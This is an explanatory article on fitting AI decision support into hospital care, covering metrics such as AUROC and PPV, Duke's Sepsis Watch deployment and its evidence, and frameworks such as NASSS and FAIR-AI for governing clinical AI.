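# Fitting AI into clinical work: stakeholders, clinicians' discretion and feedback after launch

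## What is being installed when a hospital adopts an AI model?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. It predates artificial intelligence, and many such tools do not use AI. ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, a reference page from the US government's office for health information technology, lists order sets, reminders, documentation templates and summaries of patient data among the forms of decision support. Many tools follow rules that people wrote, such as warning the clinician when two drugs interact. Developers of an AI model instead fit it to the records of past patients, and the model usually produces an estimate, such as how likely a patient is to deteriorate or to return to hospital within a month.

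In a national survey, ONC found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health record (EHR, the software that holds patients' charts) in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Among those users, 80% had models from their EHR vendor, and the most common use was to predict the course of inpatients' health or their risks. Predictive AI was in use at 86% of hospitals that belong to a larger system but only 37% of independent ones.

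A hospital that switches on a vendor's model gets a formula and a place on the screen for its output. The hospital itself has to supply most of what is needed for that output to help a patient recover.

### Risk scores, image readers and language-model assistants

Three kinds of tool are called clinical AI, and they fit into work differently. A risk score runs in the background on chart data and produces a number for every patient, whether or not anyone requested one. An image reader analyses a scan that a clinician has already ordered, so its output arrives when someone is looking for an answer. A language-model assistant produces text, such as draft replies to patients that clinicians review inside the EHR (HIT Consultant, 2026). *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* contrasts these assistants, which can take follow-up questions from clinicians, with rule-based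 alerts, which often lack specificity and come at bad moments.

Language-model tools spread quickly. In 2024, 31.5% of hospitals already had generative AI in the EHR and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to survey figures in Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

US law also treats image readers differently from some risk scores. In 2016 Congress exempted certain decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). A score computed from chart data may qualify if it meets the remaining criteria. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets those criteria, with many examples.

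### Sepsis and its treatment bundles

Many of the best-studied risk scores predict sepsis, life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. Pan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sepsis*, cite a modelled estimate of 166 million cases and 21.4 million related deaths worldwide in 2021. Developers build models for sepsis because it is common and deadly and because early treatment matters. But it is hard to predict, because no single test settles the diagnosis and experts who review the same charts often disagree about who had it. Developers therefore have to choose a definition of sepsis before they can train a model.

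Hospitals treat sepsis with bundles, which are fixed sets of care steps that staff must complete within a set time. The US version, SEP-1, comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that pays for much hospital care. According to *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (Rhee, Train and colleagues, 2025), staff have three hours to measure lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood of very sick patients), take blood cultures, give antibiotics and, if blood pressure is low or lactate is high, infuse 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight. If lactate is raised, they must measure it again by six hours. Patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure stays low despite fluids, need further steps. A case fails if staff miss any required step, and *Are SEP-1 and blood culture stewardship at odds?* (Ryder, Cawcutt and colleagues,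 2026) says that payment depends on the measure.

### From the chart to the patient

When a patient arrives at an emergency department confused and breathing fast, a nurse types in the vital signs and the laboratory returns some blood results. The model has only these data, which it reads from the EHR. *Opportunities and Challenges in Using National EHR Networks for AI* (Kukhareva, Gouripeddi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this stage fails when staff enter data late, sites code the same information differently, or some facts exist only in free text. A lactate result may also be missing because nobody yet suspects sepsis enough to order the test, which is when a prediction would be most useful.

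The model computes a score from these inputs, and many systems recompute it throughout the patient's stay. The score can be wrong because medicine is uncertain, or because the hospital's patients or its testing and charting habits differ from those in the model's training data. Kukhareva and colleagues report that models often need recalibration on local data before they work well, and that many health systems lack the staff and computing to do it.

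Someone then has to decide how high a score must be before the system alerts anyone. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) argues that this threshold is a medical choice that no statistical formula can make. Its example is a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If surgeons perform the more extensive operation whenever the estimate reaches 10%, they accept up to nine unneeded extensive operations for each needed one. In general, a threshold *t* implies that the benefit of treating a true case is (1 − *t*)/*t* times the harm of treating a false one, which at 10% is nine times. Clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds for this model ranging from 5% to 40%. Two hospitals that installed it with thresholds at opposite ends of that range would in practice have different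 tools, because they would treat patients with estimates between 5% and 40% differently.

When a score passes the threshold, the system has to alert someone. A standard rule of thumb, which *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* cites as the "five rights", is that designers of decision support must choose the right information, recipient, format, channel and time. An alert can fail on any of these. For example, if a pop-up opens while a physician is prescribing for another patient, the physician will probably click it away without thinking about it. Repetition makes this worse, because people who have received many useless alerts tend to ignore new ones, which is known as alert fatigue.

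The clinician who receives the alert has to judge it. They may override a correct alert, meaning they dismiss it or decide against it, or they may accept one that other evidence should have led them to reject, a tendency known as automation bias.

Once the physician agrees that the patient may have sepsis, the right response still depends on how likely sepsis is and whether the patient is in shock. According to *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle*, the 2026 guidelines of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international effort to standardise care, call for immediate antibiotics in septic shock and for antibiotics ideally within an hour when sepsis is definite or probable. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, they recommend a quick assessment first, with up to three hours before treatment. The physician cannot tell from a high score which of these groups the patient belongs to. The guidelines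 don't settle every case either, because most of their recommendations rest on low-quality evidence, as Azevedo, Myatra and Hammond (2026) acknowledge in *Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice*.

Care can also fail after everyone has agreed on what to do. Rhee and colleagues reviewed the charts of 590 sepsis patients at four teaching hospitals and found that 43% had not received the full SEP-1 bundle. The most common first failure, in 31% of those cases, was giving too little fluid within three hours. In another 20%, nobody repeated the lactate test in time, which an earlier warning would not obviously prevent.

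The last link, from the action to the patient's health, is weaker than one might expect. In the same study, the odds of dying in hospital for patients who got the complete bundle were 0.60 times those for other patients. After the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses, severity and how confusing the case looked on arrival, the ratio was 1.08, with a range of uncertainty from 0.61 to 1.91. Patients with simpler cases were apparently both easier to treat with the complete bundle and more likely to survive. A hospital therefore cannot count each additional completed bundle as a life saved, though the range is too wide to show that the bundle does nothing.

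A chain like this fails more often than people might expect. If six links each worked 90% of the time and failed independently, the whole chain would work about 53% of the time.

Only one of those links is the model, so the whole is better thought of as a socio-technical system, meaning a technology together with the people, routines, institutions and power relations that determine what it does in use. The phrase is older than clinical AI, but *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) makes it central to an account of Sepsis Watch, a sepsis tool that Duke University's hospital built for itself. The paper argues that the use of such a tool can't be separated from the people and institutions around it, or from their beliefs and hierarchies. Hierarchy matters because a nurse who sees a high score may have no authority to order antibiotics.

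The definition is broad and arguably covers the entire hospital. It is mainly useful for working out what went wrong. When patients fare no better after a launch, the cause may lie in any of the parts it covers, and retraining the model fixes only one of them. The definition also means that more people's cooperation matters. A stakeholder is anyone whose work, authority or health the tool affects, including the nurse who makes the extra calls, the physician who takes them, the manager who has to find the staff, the IT department, the vendor and the patient.

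### How many calls for each true case?

Reports on a model's accuracy usually lead with a single number that leaves out the work the model creates. Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis model on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 develop sepsis. The model flags 200 patients, 40 of whom develop sepsis.

| | Develop sepsis | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 790 | 800 |
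| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have or develop the condition, here 40 of 200, or 20%. If staff telephone every flagged patient, they make five calls for every true case and still miss ten patients with the condition. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what staff do in response to a flag. Five short calls may be reasonable to catch one case of sepsis early, but five courses of strong antibiotics are harder to justify.

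The main performance figure reported for a model is generally the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect ranking. Because the AUROC sums up the ranking over every possible threshold, it does not depend on the threshold the hospital chose. Raising the threshold in the example until the model flags only 80 patients, 25 of them true cases, would leave the AUROC unchanged. Staff would make about three calls per true case but miss half of all sepsis cases.

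The AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare the condition is. If a hospital moves the original model to a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, and it ranks patients exactly as well as before, it still catches 80% of cases (8 patients) and flags about 17% of everyone else (167 patients). Staff now make 22 calls for each true case. The AUROC stays the same because it compares one patient who has the condition with one who does not, regardless of how many there are of each.

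Methodologists disagree, mostly over wording, about whether the AUROC (or C-statistic) is misleading. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, call it potentially misleading for hospital warning scores because deterioration is so rare on any given day. Van Calster and colleagues reject the word "misleading" because the AUROC properly measures ranking, but they add that no AUROC value, however high, makes a model useful. On either view, a buyer needs the sensitivity and the PPV at the threshold staff will use, as *Transforming sepsis management* also recommends.

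Results for a sepsis model used by hundreds of US hospitals support this. The EHR vendor Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its model, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled external evaluations and found 0.65, with very large differences between sites. The second version ranks patients better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, but the PPV was low and the alert burden was high.

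Even the PPV depends on what one counts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results for the second version in two ways. Counting each hospital stay once, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV 14.5%, or about seven flagged patients per true case. Counting each prediction separately, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. A manager who wants to know how many patients will need a second look should use the first pair of numbers, but the second better reflects the workday of a nurse who gets an alert at every new high score.

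Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 patients given a 30% risk go on to have the event. The AUROC does not measure this either. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though a patient almost certain to have cancer would then appear safe. Calibration matters most when clinicians read the score as a probability. In Sepsis Watch, the hospital marked patients as high-risk when their score exceeded 60%, and the PPV at that threshold was 20%. Had the score been a calibrated probability of the same event, at least 60 in every 100 of those patients would have had sepsis. It is safer to read such a score as a position on a scale than as a probability.

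These measures also apply to image-reading models, with scans in place of patients. They fit language-model assistants badly because a drafted reply has no score or threshold and can contain both correct and incorrect sentences.

### Two meanings of "feedback"

People who run these tools use "feedback" for two processes that have little in common. In user feedback, clinicians and other users tell them, for example, that the calls come during shift change or that the screen hides the one laboratory value everybody wants. This happens in meetings, emails and corridor conversations. Sendak and colleagues mean user feedback when they recommend "ongoing feedback loops".

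In an outcome feedback loop, a model's output changes treatment, which changes the outcomes that people later use to judge or retrain the model. This happens even if no one gives any feedback. In the earlier example, if early antibiotics prevent sepsis in 10 of the 40 patients whom the model rightly flagged, the charts will show only 30 cases among the 200 flagged patients. The PPV will appear to have dropped from 20% to 15%, although the model did what the hospital bought it to do. A developer who retrains the model on those charts trains the next version to rate patients like these 10 as low-risk.

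Kukhareva and colleagues sensibly propose that health systems compare a model's predictions with what then happened to patients, investigate the discrepancies and revise the model accordingly. But some discrepancies will be successes, in which the prediction prompted treatment that prevented the predicted outcome. User feedback is unlikely to identify these, because a case of sepsis that treatment prevented can look just like a false alarm in the chart.

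## How did Duke fit Sepsis Watch into its emergency department?

Before Sepsis Watch, Duke University Hospital had a warning system for deteriorating patients that staff mostly ignored. It used the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs, and alerted staff through pop-ups in the EHR. According to a case study by Sendak and colleagues, the pop-up appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, the in-house group that later built Sepsis Watch, acknowledges that the old alert failed to reduce deaths or unplanned transfers to intensive care and left nurses with alert fatigue.

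Front-line physicians proposed a new project in October 2015. According to a companion study, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* by Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), clinical leaders found that patients often received individual items of the SEP-1 bundle, but staff then missed the follow-up steps due at three and six hours. One physician urged the team to "think beyond detection", and most of the software they built tracks treatment after a physician has decided to treat for sepsis. Completing the bundle became the project's main goal, although the link between completion and survival is uncertain. The team started in the emergency department because 68% of sepsis cases appeared within 24 hours of a patient's arrival there. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports that the department has about 80,000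 visits a year.

### The model

*Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* (Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) counted a patient as a case of sepsis if they had at least two signs of body-wide inflammation, an order for a blood culture and at least one sign of organ failure. Software can check all of these in the chart, and the definition is close to the federal one. But however ill patients were, they could not count as cases unless a clinician suspected infection and ordered a blood culture. The model therefore learned to predict clinicians' suspicion as well as disease. Its inputs also included clinicians' actions, such as giving antibiotics or measuring lactate, because these improved its predictions.

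The team developed the model on 42,979 admissions from 2014 and 2015, with 86 variables for each. Chart data are irregular. A nurse may record a heart rate every hour, but the laboratory may measure lactate only once or not at all. The prediction part of the model needs a value for every hour, so the team used a Gaussian process to fill the gaps.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. It starts from all the smooth paths that a patient's lactate might have taken and gives more weight to those that pass near the readings. This produces an estimate for any hour, with more uncertainty the further that hour is from the nearest reading. Duke's version modelled all the measurements together. In the standard form of such a model, the covariance between measurement *m* at time *t* and measurement *n* at time *t′* is *K*(*m*, *n*) × *k*(*t*, *t′*). The first factor expresses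 how closely the two measurements are related, and the second shrinks as the times move apart. A falling blood pressure can therefore change the estimate of a lactate level that nobody has measured.

Each hour, a recurrent neural network took in the estimated values, markers for missing measurements, and fixed facts such as age and earlier illnesses. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and updates a running summary, *h*(*t*) = *g*(*h*(*t* − 1), *x*(*t*)), where *x*(*t*) holds the current hour's inputs and *g* is a function the network learns from past patients. From this summary, the network computed a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that the patient would meet the sepsis definition within four hours.

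Bedoya and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.88 for the model, against 0.84 for a random forest (a simpler method that averages many decision trees) and 0.62 for NEWS. Their estimates for a fixed number of alarms are more useful to a manager. At three alarms an hour, the model would catch 10.5 of the 17.9 daily sepsis cases a median of five hours early, with a sensitivity of 59% and a PPV of about 15%. At the same alarm rate, NEWS would catch 3.0 cases and the random forest 10.1. The random forest would therefore provide nearly all of the improvement over NEWS.

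The hospital also launched a simpler version than the one in Bedoya and colleagues' paper, using the network without the Gaussian process. Bedoya and colleagues thought their model's advantage probably came from combining the two. According to the implementation study by Sendak and colleagues, leaving out the Gaussian process saved engineering work and reduced performance only slightly.

### From score to telephone call

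The team did not want to send more alerts to people who had learned to dismiss them, so it assigned Sepsis Watch to the rapid response nurses. These nurses go to deteriorating patients anywhere in the hospital and had previously had little contact with emergency physicians.

One of these nurses carried a tablet that showed a card for each emergency patient. The card turned red if the hourly score passed 60%, and black if the patient already met the sepsis definition, which a separate set of rules checked every five minutes. For each red or black card, the nurse telephoned the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. If the physician saw no need to treat for sepsis, the nurse moved the card to a list of screened patients. If the physician agreed that the patient needed treatment, the nurse moved it to a treatment list and a timer started for the three-hour and six-hour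 steps, as Duke Health's *Duke's Augmented Intelligence System Helps Prevent Sepsis in the ED* explains. The nurse then watched for missed steps. The emergency staff gave all the treatment, and the nurse could neither diagnose sepsis nor start treatment alone. The physicians did not see the app and learned of its alerts through the nurse's calls.

The team settled on the 60% threshold by discussing workload, and agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check that the threshold made sense. The actual load was much lower than four alerts an hour, with about seven patients at high risk and about 14 meeting the sepsis definition on an average day.

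Two thirds of the calls were about patients whom fixed rules had identified without a neural network. If the threshold's PPV of 20% applied patient by patient, only one or two of the model's own seven flags a day would have been for people who went on to develop sepsis. Much of the daily work must have been telling physicians about patients who already met the definition and making sure that somebody finished their treatment. This fits the original account of the problem, but it also means that any success of Sepsis Watch is weak evidence for deep learning.

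### Silent trial and launch

For three months before launch, the team ran a silent trial, running the model on live patient data without showing its output to the staff giving care. The software had not used real-time data before, and the team had to correct for changes in how the hospital formatted it. The first four users, all clinicians who had helped design the system, tried it during the trial, with instructions to contact the treating team if they saw a patient who needed immediate help.

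The hospital's $700 million EHR could not run the model, so the team and the vendor held weekly calls for six months to work out how to get data from the EHR to the model quickly enough. According to the implementation study, the total effort took about 8,000 staff hours, or roughly four people working for a year, not counting the many students and trainees who helped.

In the last four weeks before launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week on meetings between nurses, emergency physicians and ward doctors. Clinicians promoted the system to their colleagues as a home-grown answer to a local problem, while the statisticians stayed in the background. Nobody used the term "artificial intelligence" in any presentation. The system went live at noon on 5 November 2018, operated by a nurse who had helped design it. The department's medical director had warned physicians to expect calls,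 but awareness was still poor in the first few weeks, and the directors had to announce the system again.

### Keeping it under control

The team wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet for clinical staff, modelled partly on prescription drug labels. It lists the model's purpose, its AUROC on past data and the situations in which staff should not use it, including intensive care, because the team had not trained or tested the model there. The sheet also states that the score is not a diagnosis and comes without reasons, and that the model should be switched off if staff raise concerns about how people are using it or if its performance deteriorates. When Sendak and colleagues published the sheet, the entry for performance in live use still read "TBD" (to be determined).

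A governance committee of nursing, physician, IT and innovation leaders met every month. It received weekly figures on patient numbers and the completion of each bundle item, discussed cases in which treatment had failed, and approved changes. At first the rapid response nurse telephoned a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass messages to the bedside nurse. After staff reported problems, the committee had the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse directly. Two months into the pilot, a new version of the app began to show the treatments a physician had ordered as well as those staff had completed.

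Before launch, the clinical team set targets for improvement and discussed turning the system off if it missed them. A data safety monitoring board, made up of senior clinical researchers and the chief nursing officer, oversaw safety and effectiveness. Sendak and colleagues call this board external, but the chief nursing officer was probably Duke's own, in which case the board was external to the project but not to the hospital.

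The system was available 99.34% of the time during the six-month pilot, with about 29 hours of interruption. The team recorded one planned update, two failures of the web application and one occasion when the data stopped refreshing. The refresh failure is arguably the most dangerous, because a nurse may not notice that the data is old. Uptime doesn't measure whether the scores are right, so the team also tracked counts and averages of the model's inputs and outputs, and kept the live app on a 55-inch screen in its office.

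### The four practices

Sendak and colleagues draw four practices from this project for developers of such tools. The first is to define the problem in context, which at Duke meant starting with missed treatment steps and only then choosing a technology. The second is to build relationships with stakeholders from the beginning and pay for the time this takes. Duke created a full-time post to work with clinicians and the departments involved. The third is to respect professional discretion by using the software to support physicians as they make a diagnosis. The fourth is to keep feedback going between designers and users, with some way to act on it.

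The evidence for these practices comes from a single project that its own builders regard as a success. An independently funded anthropologist contributed observations, and the study drew on 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation, so it doesn't rely only on the team's memories. But the authors state that they helped develop the tool. Bedoya and colleagues' conflict-of-interest statement lists Sendak and ten others as inventors of the model, which Duke licensed to a company, Cohere Med. Sendak seems to recognise the general problem. In Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*, he hoped for standardised trials with guidance from outside partners who have no stake in the results.

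The old NEWS alert, which failed in the same hospital, offers a limited comparison. Duke changed almost everything between the two systems: the model, the recipient of the alert, the channel, the training and the tracking of treatment. Any one of these changes might explain why staff used Sepsis Watch. Sending alerts to a nurse instead of showing them as pop-ups could have accounted for much of the difference, with or without monthly committee meetings.

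### Can clinicians trust a score without reasons?

The Duke team gave up interpretability (people's ability to understand how a model reaches its output) for performance. They disagreed with the many writers on medical AI who hold that clinicians can trust a model only if it is interpretable. The title of the case study, *The Human Body is a Black Box*, is a team member's reply to the common complaint that nobody can see inside models like theirs.

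Sendak and colleagues argue that clinicians can trust a tool without fully understanding how it works, for reasons such as tests on local data, honest documentation and experience with the tool. Clinicians already act on information whose origin they do not fully understand, and the main example is laboratory tests. A physician knows how often a test misses a disease but usually could not explain the chemistry. Medicine also treats illnesses without knowing their causes. The causes of sepsis are poorly understood, so it is unclear what a good explanation of a sepsis score would contain, and the standard treatment is largely the same whatever the cause. Researchers do not agree on what "interpretable" means, and clinicians may prefer to spend their attention on patients.

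This is a good argument against requiring developers to provide explanations of every model to every user. But the comparison with laboratory tests is weaker than it seems because, as Sendak and colleagues point out, physicians can rely on those tests because regulation makes them reliable. US laboratories need federal certification, and for many tests they must regularly analyse samples from an outside body that checks their answers. Sepsis Watch was not subject to a similar system. The team worked with regulatory officials to make sure that the tool counted as decision support and not as a diagnostic device. Duke, which had built the model, then had to vouch for its reliability itself.

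That legal position is also awkward because the 2016 exemption for decision-support software requires that clinicians be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation. A physician can review the patient's chart after a call from the nurse, but it is debatable whether that amounts to reviewing the basis for a score that comes without reasons.

A laboratory can also check its lactate analyser against a sample with a known concentration, but a hospital has no such reference for the risk of sepsis in the next four hours. Even experts who read the same chart disagree about who has sepsis. The score also depends partly on what clinicians order, so it may become less accurate when their ordering habits change, even if the software is working perfectly.

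Interpretability can help people find a model's errors as well as win clinicians' trust. In the best-known case, from pneumonia research that Sendak and colleagues cite for a different point, a model learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals treated those patients more intensively. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have put them in danger. Researchers noticed the problem because they could read the model's rules. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, so local validation, Duke's main substitute for interpretability, can miss such errors.

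What happened at Duke only partly supports the argument. Nurses and physicians used an unexplained score for months, but Sendak and colleagues observed that staff may have trusted it too much at first, before they had good grounds to, and later adjusted. Physicians still wanted reasons, and nurses began reading each patient's chart before calling the physician, which nobody had planned. The reasons came from a person who had looked at the patient's data, which may be better than a list of influential variables on a screen. This arrangement depends on having a skilled nurse with time to read the chart.

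### Results

Duke registered a study of Sepsis Watch before the launch. *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry record, lists 32,003 emergency patients and no control group. The primary outcome was completion of the treatment bundle. The secondary outcomes were deaths, need for intensive care and length of stay. The team also planned to check whether patients received too much treatment.

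The team considered randomising but chose to compare patients before and after the launch, because there were only a few trained nurses at one site and what they learned from the tool would have affected their care of the comparison patients too. This is a fair practical reason, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from other changes made at the same time. For instance, federal officials were moving towards publishing hospitals' SEP-1 results, which gave Duke a reason to improve with or without a model. The launch also included training in how to recognise and treat sepsis.

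Eight years after the launch, no journal appears to have published Sepsis Watch's results for patients. The implementation study contains only baseline figures. Among 1,377 patients with sepsis in 2018, 50.9% received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. In January 2024, researchers who had studied a different model wrote in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that theirs was the first result they knew of to link live use of a deep-learning model to better outcomes for sepsis patients. A 2025 review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, credits Sepsis Watch with improved bundle compliance, but the percentages it quotes are Duke's figures from before the launch.

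Several less formal sources make claims about results. Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* covers early results that a Duke manager presented at a 2019 conference. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation states on its website that compliance has doubled, and it gives newer figures in its annual report, *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025). HIMSS, a health-technology trade body, published other claims in a marketing case study, *Squeaky Clean Data Strategy That Prevents Sepsis*.

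| Source | Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Health Data Management | Bundle compliance, Duke University Hospital | 28% to 63% |
| Duke Institute for Health Innovation, website | Three-hour SEP-1 compliance | Doubled |
| HIMSS | SEP-1 compliance, Duke University Hospital | 31% to 68% |
| HIMSS | Sepsis deaths, three Duke hospitals | 8% to 5.5% |
| Duke Institute for Health Innovation, 2025 report | SEP-1 compliance | Up 89% |
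| Duke Institute for Health Innovation, 2025 report | Observed-to-expected mortality | Down 27% |

Compliance probably did rise a good deal, since all the claims agree on the direction and the doubling refers to figures that Duke reports quarterly to the federal government. It is less clear how much of the rise came from Sepsis Watch. HIMSS also credits the tool with an increase from 49% to 73% at Duke Regional Hospital, but Duke's accounts differ on when that hospital got it. According to the implementation study, Sepsis Watch spread to both of Duke's community hospitals in June 2019. The 2025 report mentions only Duke Raleigh for that month and gives June 2024 as the launch date at Duke Regional. If the later date is right, compliance at Duke Regional rose without the tool.

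The mortality figures deserve more doubt. None comes with a description of the method, and HIMSS, which presents the improvement as a success for its own hospital-rating scheme, is careless with numbers. It puts false alerts under the old system at 63% in one place and at more than 5.5 for every true alert in another, which would be about 85%. A death rate can also fall without any lives being saved, if staff recognise more mild cases. Suppose 8 of 100 sepsis patients die. If a new tool leads staff to recognise another 45 patients with mild sepsis, all of whom would have survived anyway, the rate drops to 8 in 145, or 5.5%. Observed-to-expected mortality, which compares actual deaths with the number predicted from how ill patients were, corrects for some of this, but only as far as the prediction is accurate.

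The model's ability to rank patients has better support. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on 205,005 past visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.96. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity, was between 0.18 and 0.25, so most flags would still have been false alarms at many thresholds. Several of the model's developers co-wrote the study. No clinician at Summa acted on the scores, so the study tested the model without Duke's nurse, phone calls or committee.

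Duke has since changed the system around the model too. Sepsis Watch 2.0, which started at Duke Regional in June 2024, can send pages to clinical staff as well as show cards in an app. In its first 60 days it sent 614 pages about 436 hospital visits, according to the 2025 report. About a third of the emergency patients who triggered a page had a diagnosis of septicaemia, and 8% died in hospital. When the report came out, Duke was still assessing whether patient outcomes there had improved.

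## What do the socio-technical frameworks add, and have they been tested?

The four practices that Sendak and colleagues recommend came from one project in one hospital. Other researchers have tried to write guidance that would fit any hospital, usually as a framework, which lists the conditions around a technology that can determine whether it works. Some frameworks are for researchers studying why a technology failed, and others are for committees deciding whether to install one.

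### What each framework covers

*A new sociotechnical model for studying health information technology* (Sittig and Singh, 2010) divides any health IT system into eight dimensions: hardware and software, clinical content (the data and text in the system), the interface, people, workflow and communication, the organisation's policies and culture, outside rules, and measurement and monitoring. The dimensions depend on one another, and none ranks above the rest. For example, Duke's choice of a nurse to receive the alerts (people) also affected the interface, communication and hospital policy. The model is very general, and *Sociotechnical Cross-Country Analysis of Contextual Factors That Impact Patients' Access* also used it to study patients' access to their own records in four European countries.

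In *Beyond Adoption*, Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues (2017) developed the NASSS framework (nonadoption, abandonment, and challenges to scale-up, spread and sustainability) to explain why so many health technologies disappear after a promising pilot. Its seven domains are the illness, the technology, the technology's value to developers and patients, the people who have to adopt it, the organisation, the wider political and legal context, and how all of these adapt over time. For each question within a domain, a team judges whether the situation is simple, complicated (many interacting parts) or complex (unpredictable and hard to break into parts).

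The framework includes a domain on illness because earlier frameworks often assumed a textbook case. In the six programmes that Greenhalgh and colleagues studied, clinicians considered only a fraction of patients suitable for the technology. One programme offered GPS trackers to people with cognitive impairment who wandered from home. Eleven people were eligible, seven agreed, and three were still using the tracker at the end of the 18-month study. Sepsis would probably count as complex in this domain, regardless of the software, because it is hard to predict and define.

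McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, compare a model with a drug. A drug helps only at the right dose, on the right schedule and in the right patients, so a good trial tests the drug together with those instructions. They call this combination an "intervention ensemble". For a clinical model, it consists of the use case, the task and outcome, performance thresholds, performance in different patient groups, the conditions and limits of use, and a monitoring plan. If they are right, a hospital that installs a proven model but changes how staff use it can no longer rely on the original evidence. In these terms, the Ohio study of Duke's sepsis model tested the model without the instructions for using it.

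Their worked example is IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease in primary care clinics. In a trial at ten clinics, it correctly identified 87% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and 90% of those without it (its specificity). But when McCradden and colleagues set out the evidence for each element in 2023, they found no study of whether patients reached a specialist sooner or had fewer eye problems, and no published account of continued safety checks.

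Owoyemi (2025), in *Checklist Approach to Developing and Implementing AI in Clinical Settings*, presents the Clinical AI Sociotechnical Framework checklist. It has 35 questions, which a team answers with "yes", "no" or "partially done" at the planning, development and implementation stages. The questions include whether the team has identified likely resistance in the organisation, run a simulation with users in realistic conditions, and planned how to prevent alert fatigue.

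FAIR-AI is closer to an approval procedure. Wells, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) developed it for a large US health system and describe it in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*. A data scientist and the leader who wants the tool start with ten screening questions. If no answer raises a concern, the tool counts as low-risk, which has happened with about half of the tools reviewed so far. Otherwise they carry out a longer review, in which a single bad answer makes the tool high-risk. A governance committee then decides whether the hospital may install the tool, may only pilot or study it, or must reject it. After launch, the responsible leader must regularly confirm that staff still use the tool as approved and that it delivers the expected benefit.

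### Two frameworks applied to a ward alert

Suppose a hospital buys a model that estimates every hour how likely each ward patient is to need intensive care within 12 hours. When the estimate is high, the model pages a critical care nurse. On the hospital's past data, it flags 80% of the patients who deteriorated. At night, one nurse covers all the wards.

A team that used NASSS would have to identify the extra work the alert creates and who will do it. Suppose the model sends 14 pages a night and each visit takes half an hour, for a total of seven hours. If the nurse has four hours free after existing duties, eight of the 14 patients can be seen, and nobody has decided what happens to the other six. The team might then ask for a second nurse or raise the alert threshold before launch. NASSS also covers recurring costs and clashes with existing routines, such as ward doctors who expect to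 hear from the ward's own nurses first.

FAIR-AI includes no question about who has time for the work a tool requires. A reviewer might consider night staffing when judging whether the workflow controls the tool's risks, but nothing in the review prompts this, and financial approval is a separate process.

FAIR-AI requires evidence that a model performs well in all key groups of patients. Suppose 1,000 patients in the past data deteriorated, and 100 of them did not speak the staff's language. The model caught 738 of the other 900 (82%) but only 62 of these 100, perhaps because it relies on symptoms that nurses write down after talking to patients. It still caught 80% overall. NASSS includes a question about safety and efficacy, but it is too general to prompt anyone to look for this difference. FAIR-AI also rates a tool as high-risk if its use overlaps with end-of-life care or decisions about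 resuscitation. The committee would therefore have a reason to notice that the model will keep paging the nurse about dying patients who have chosen comfort care.

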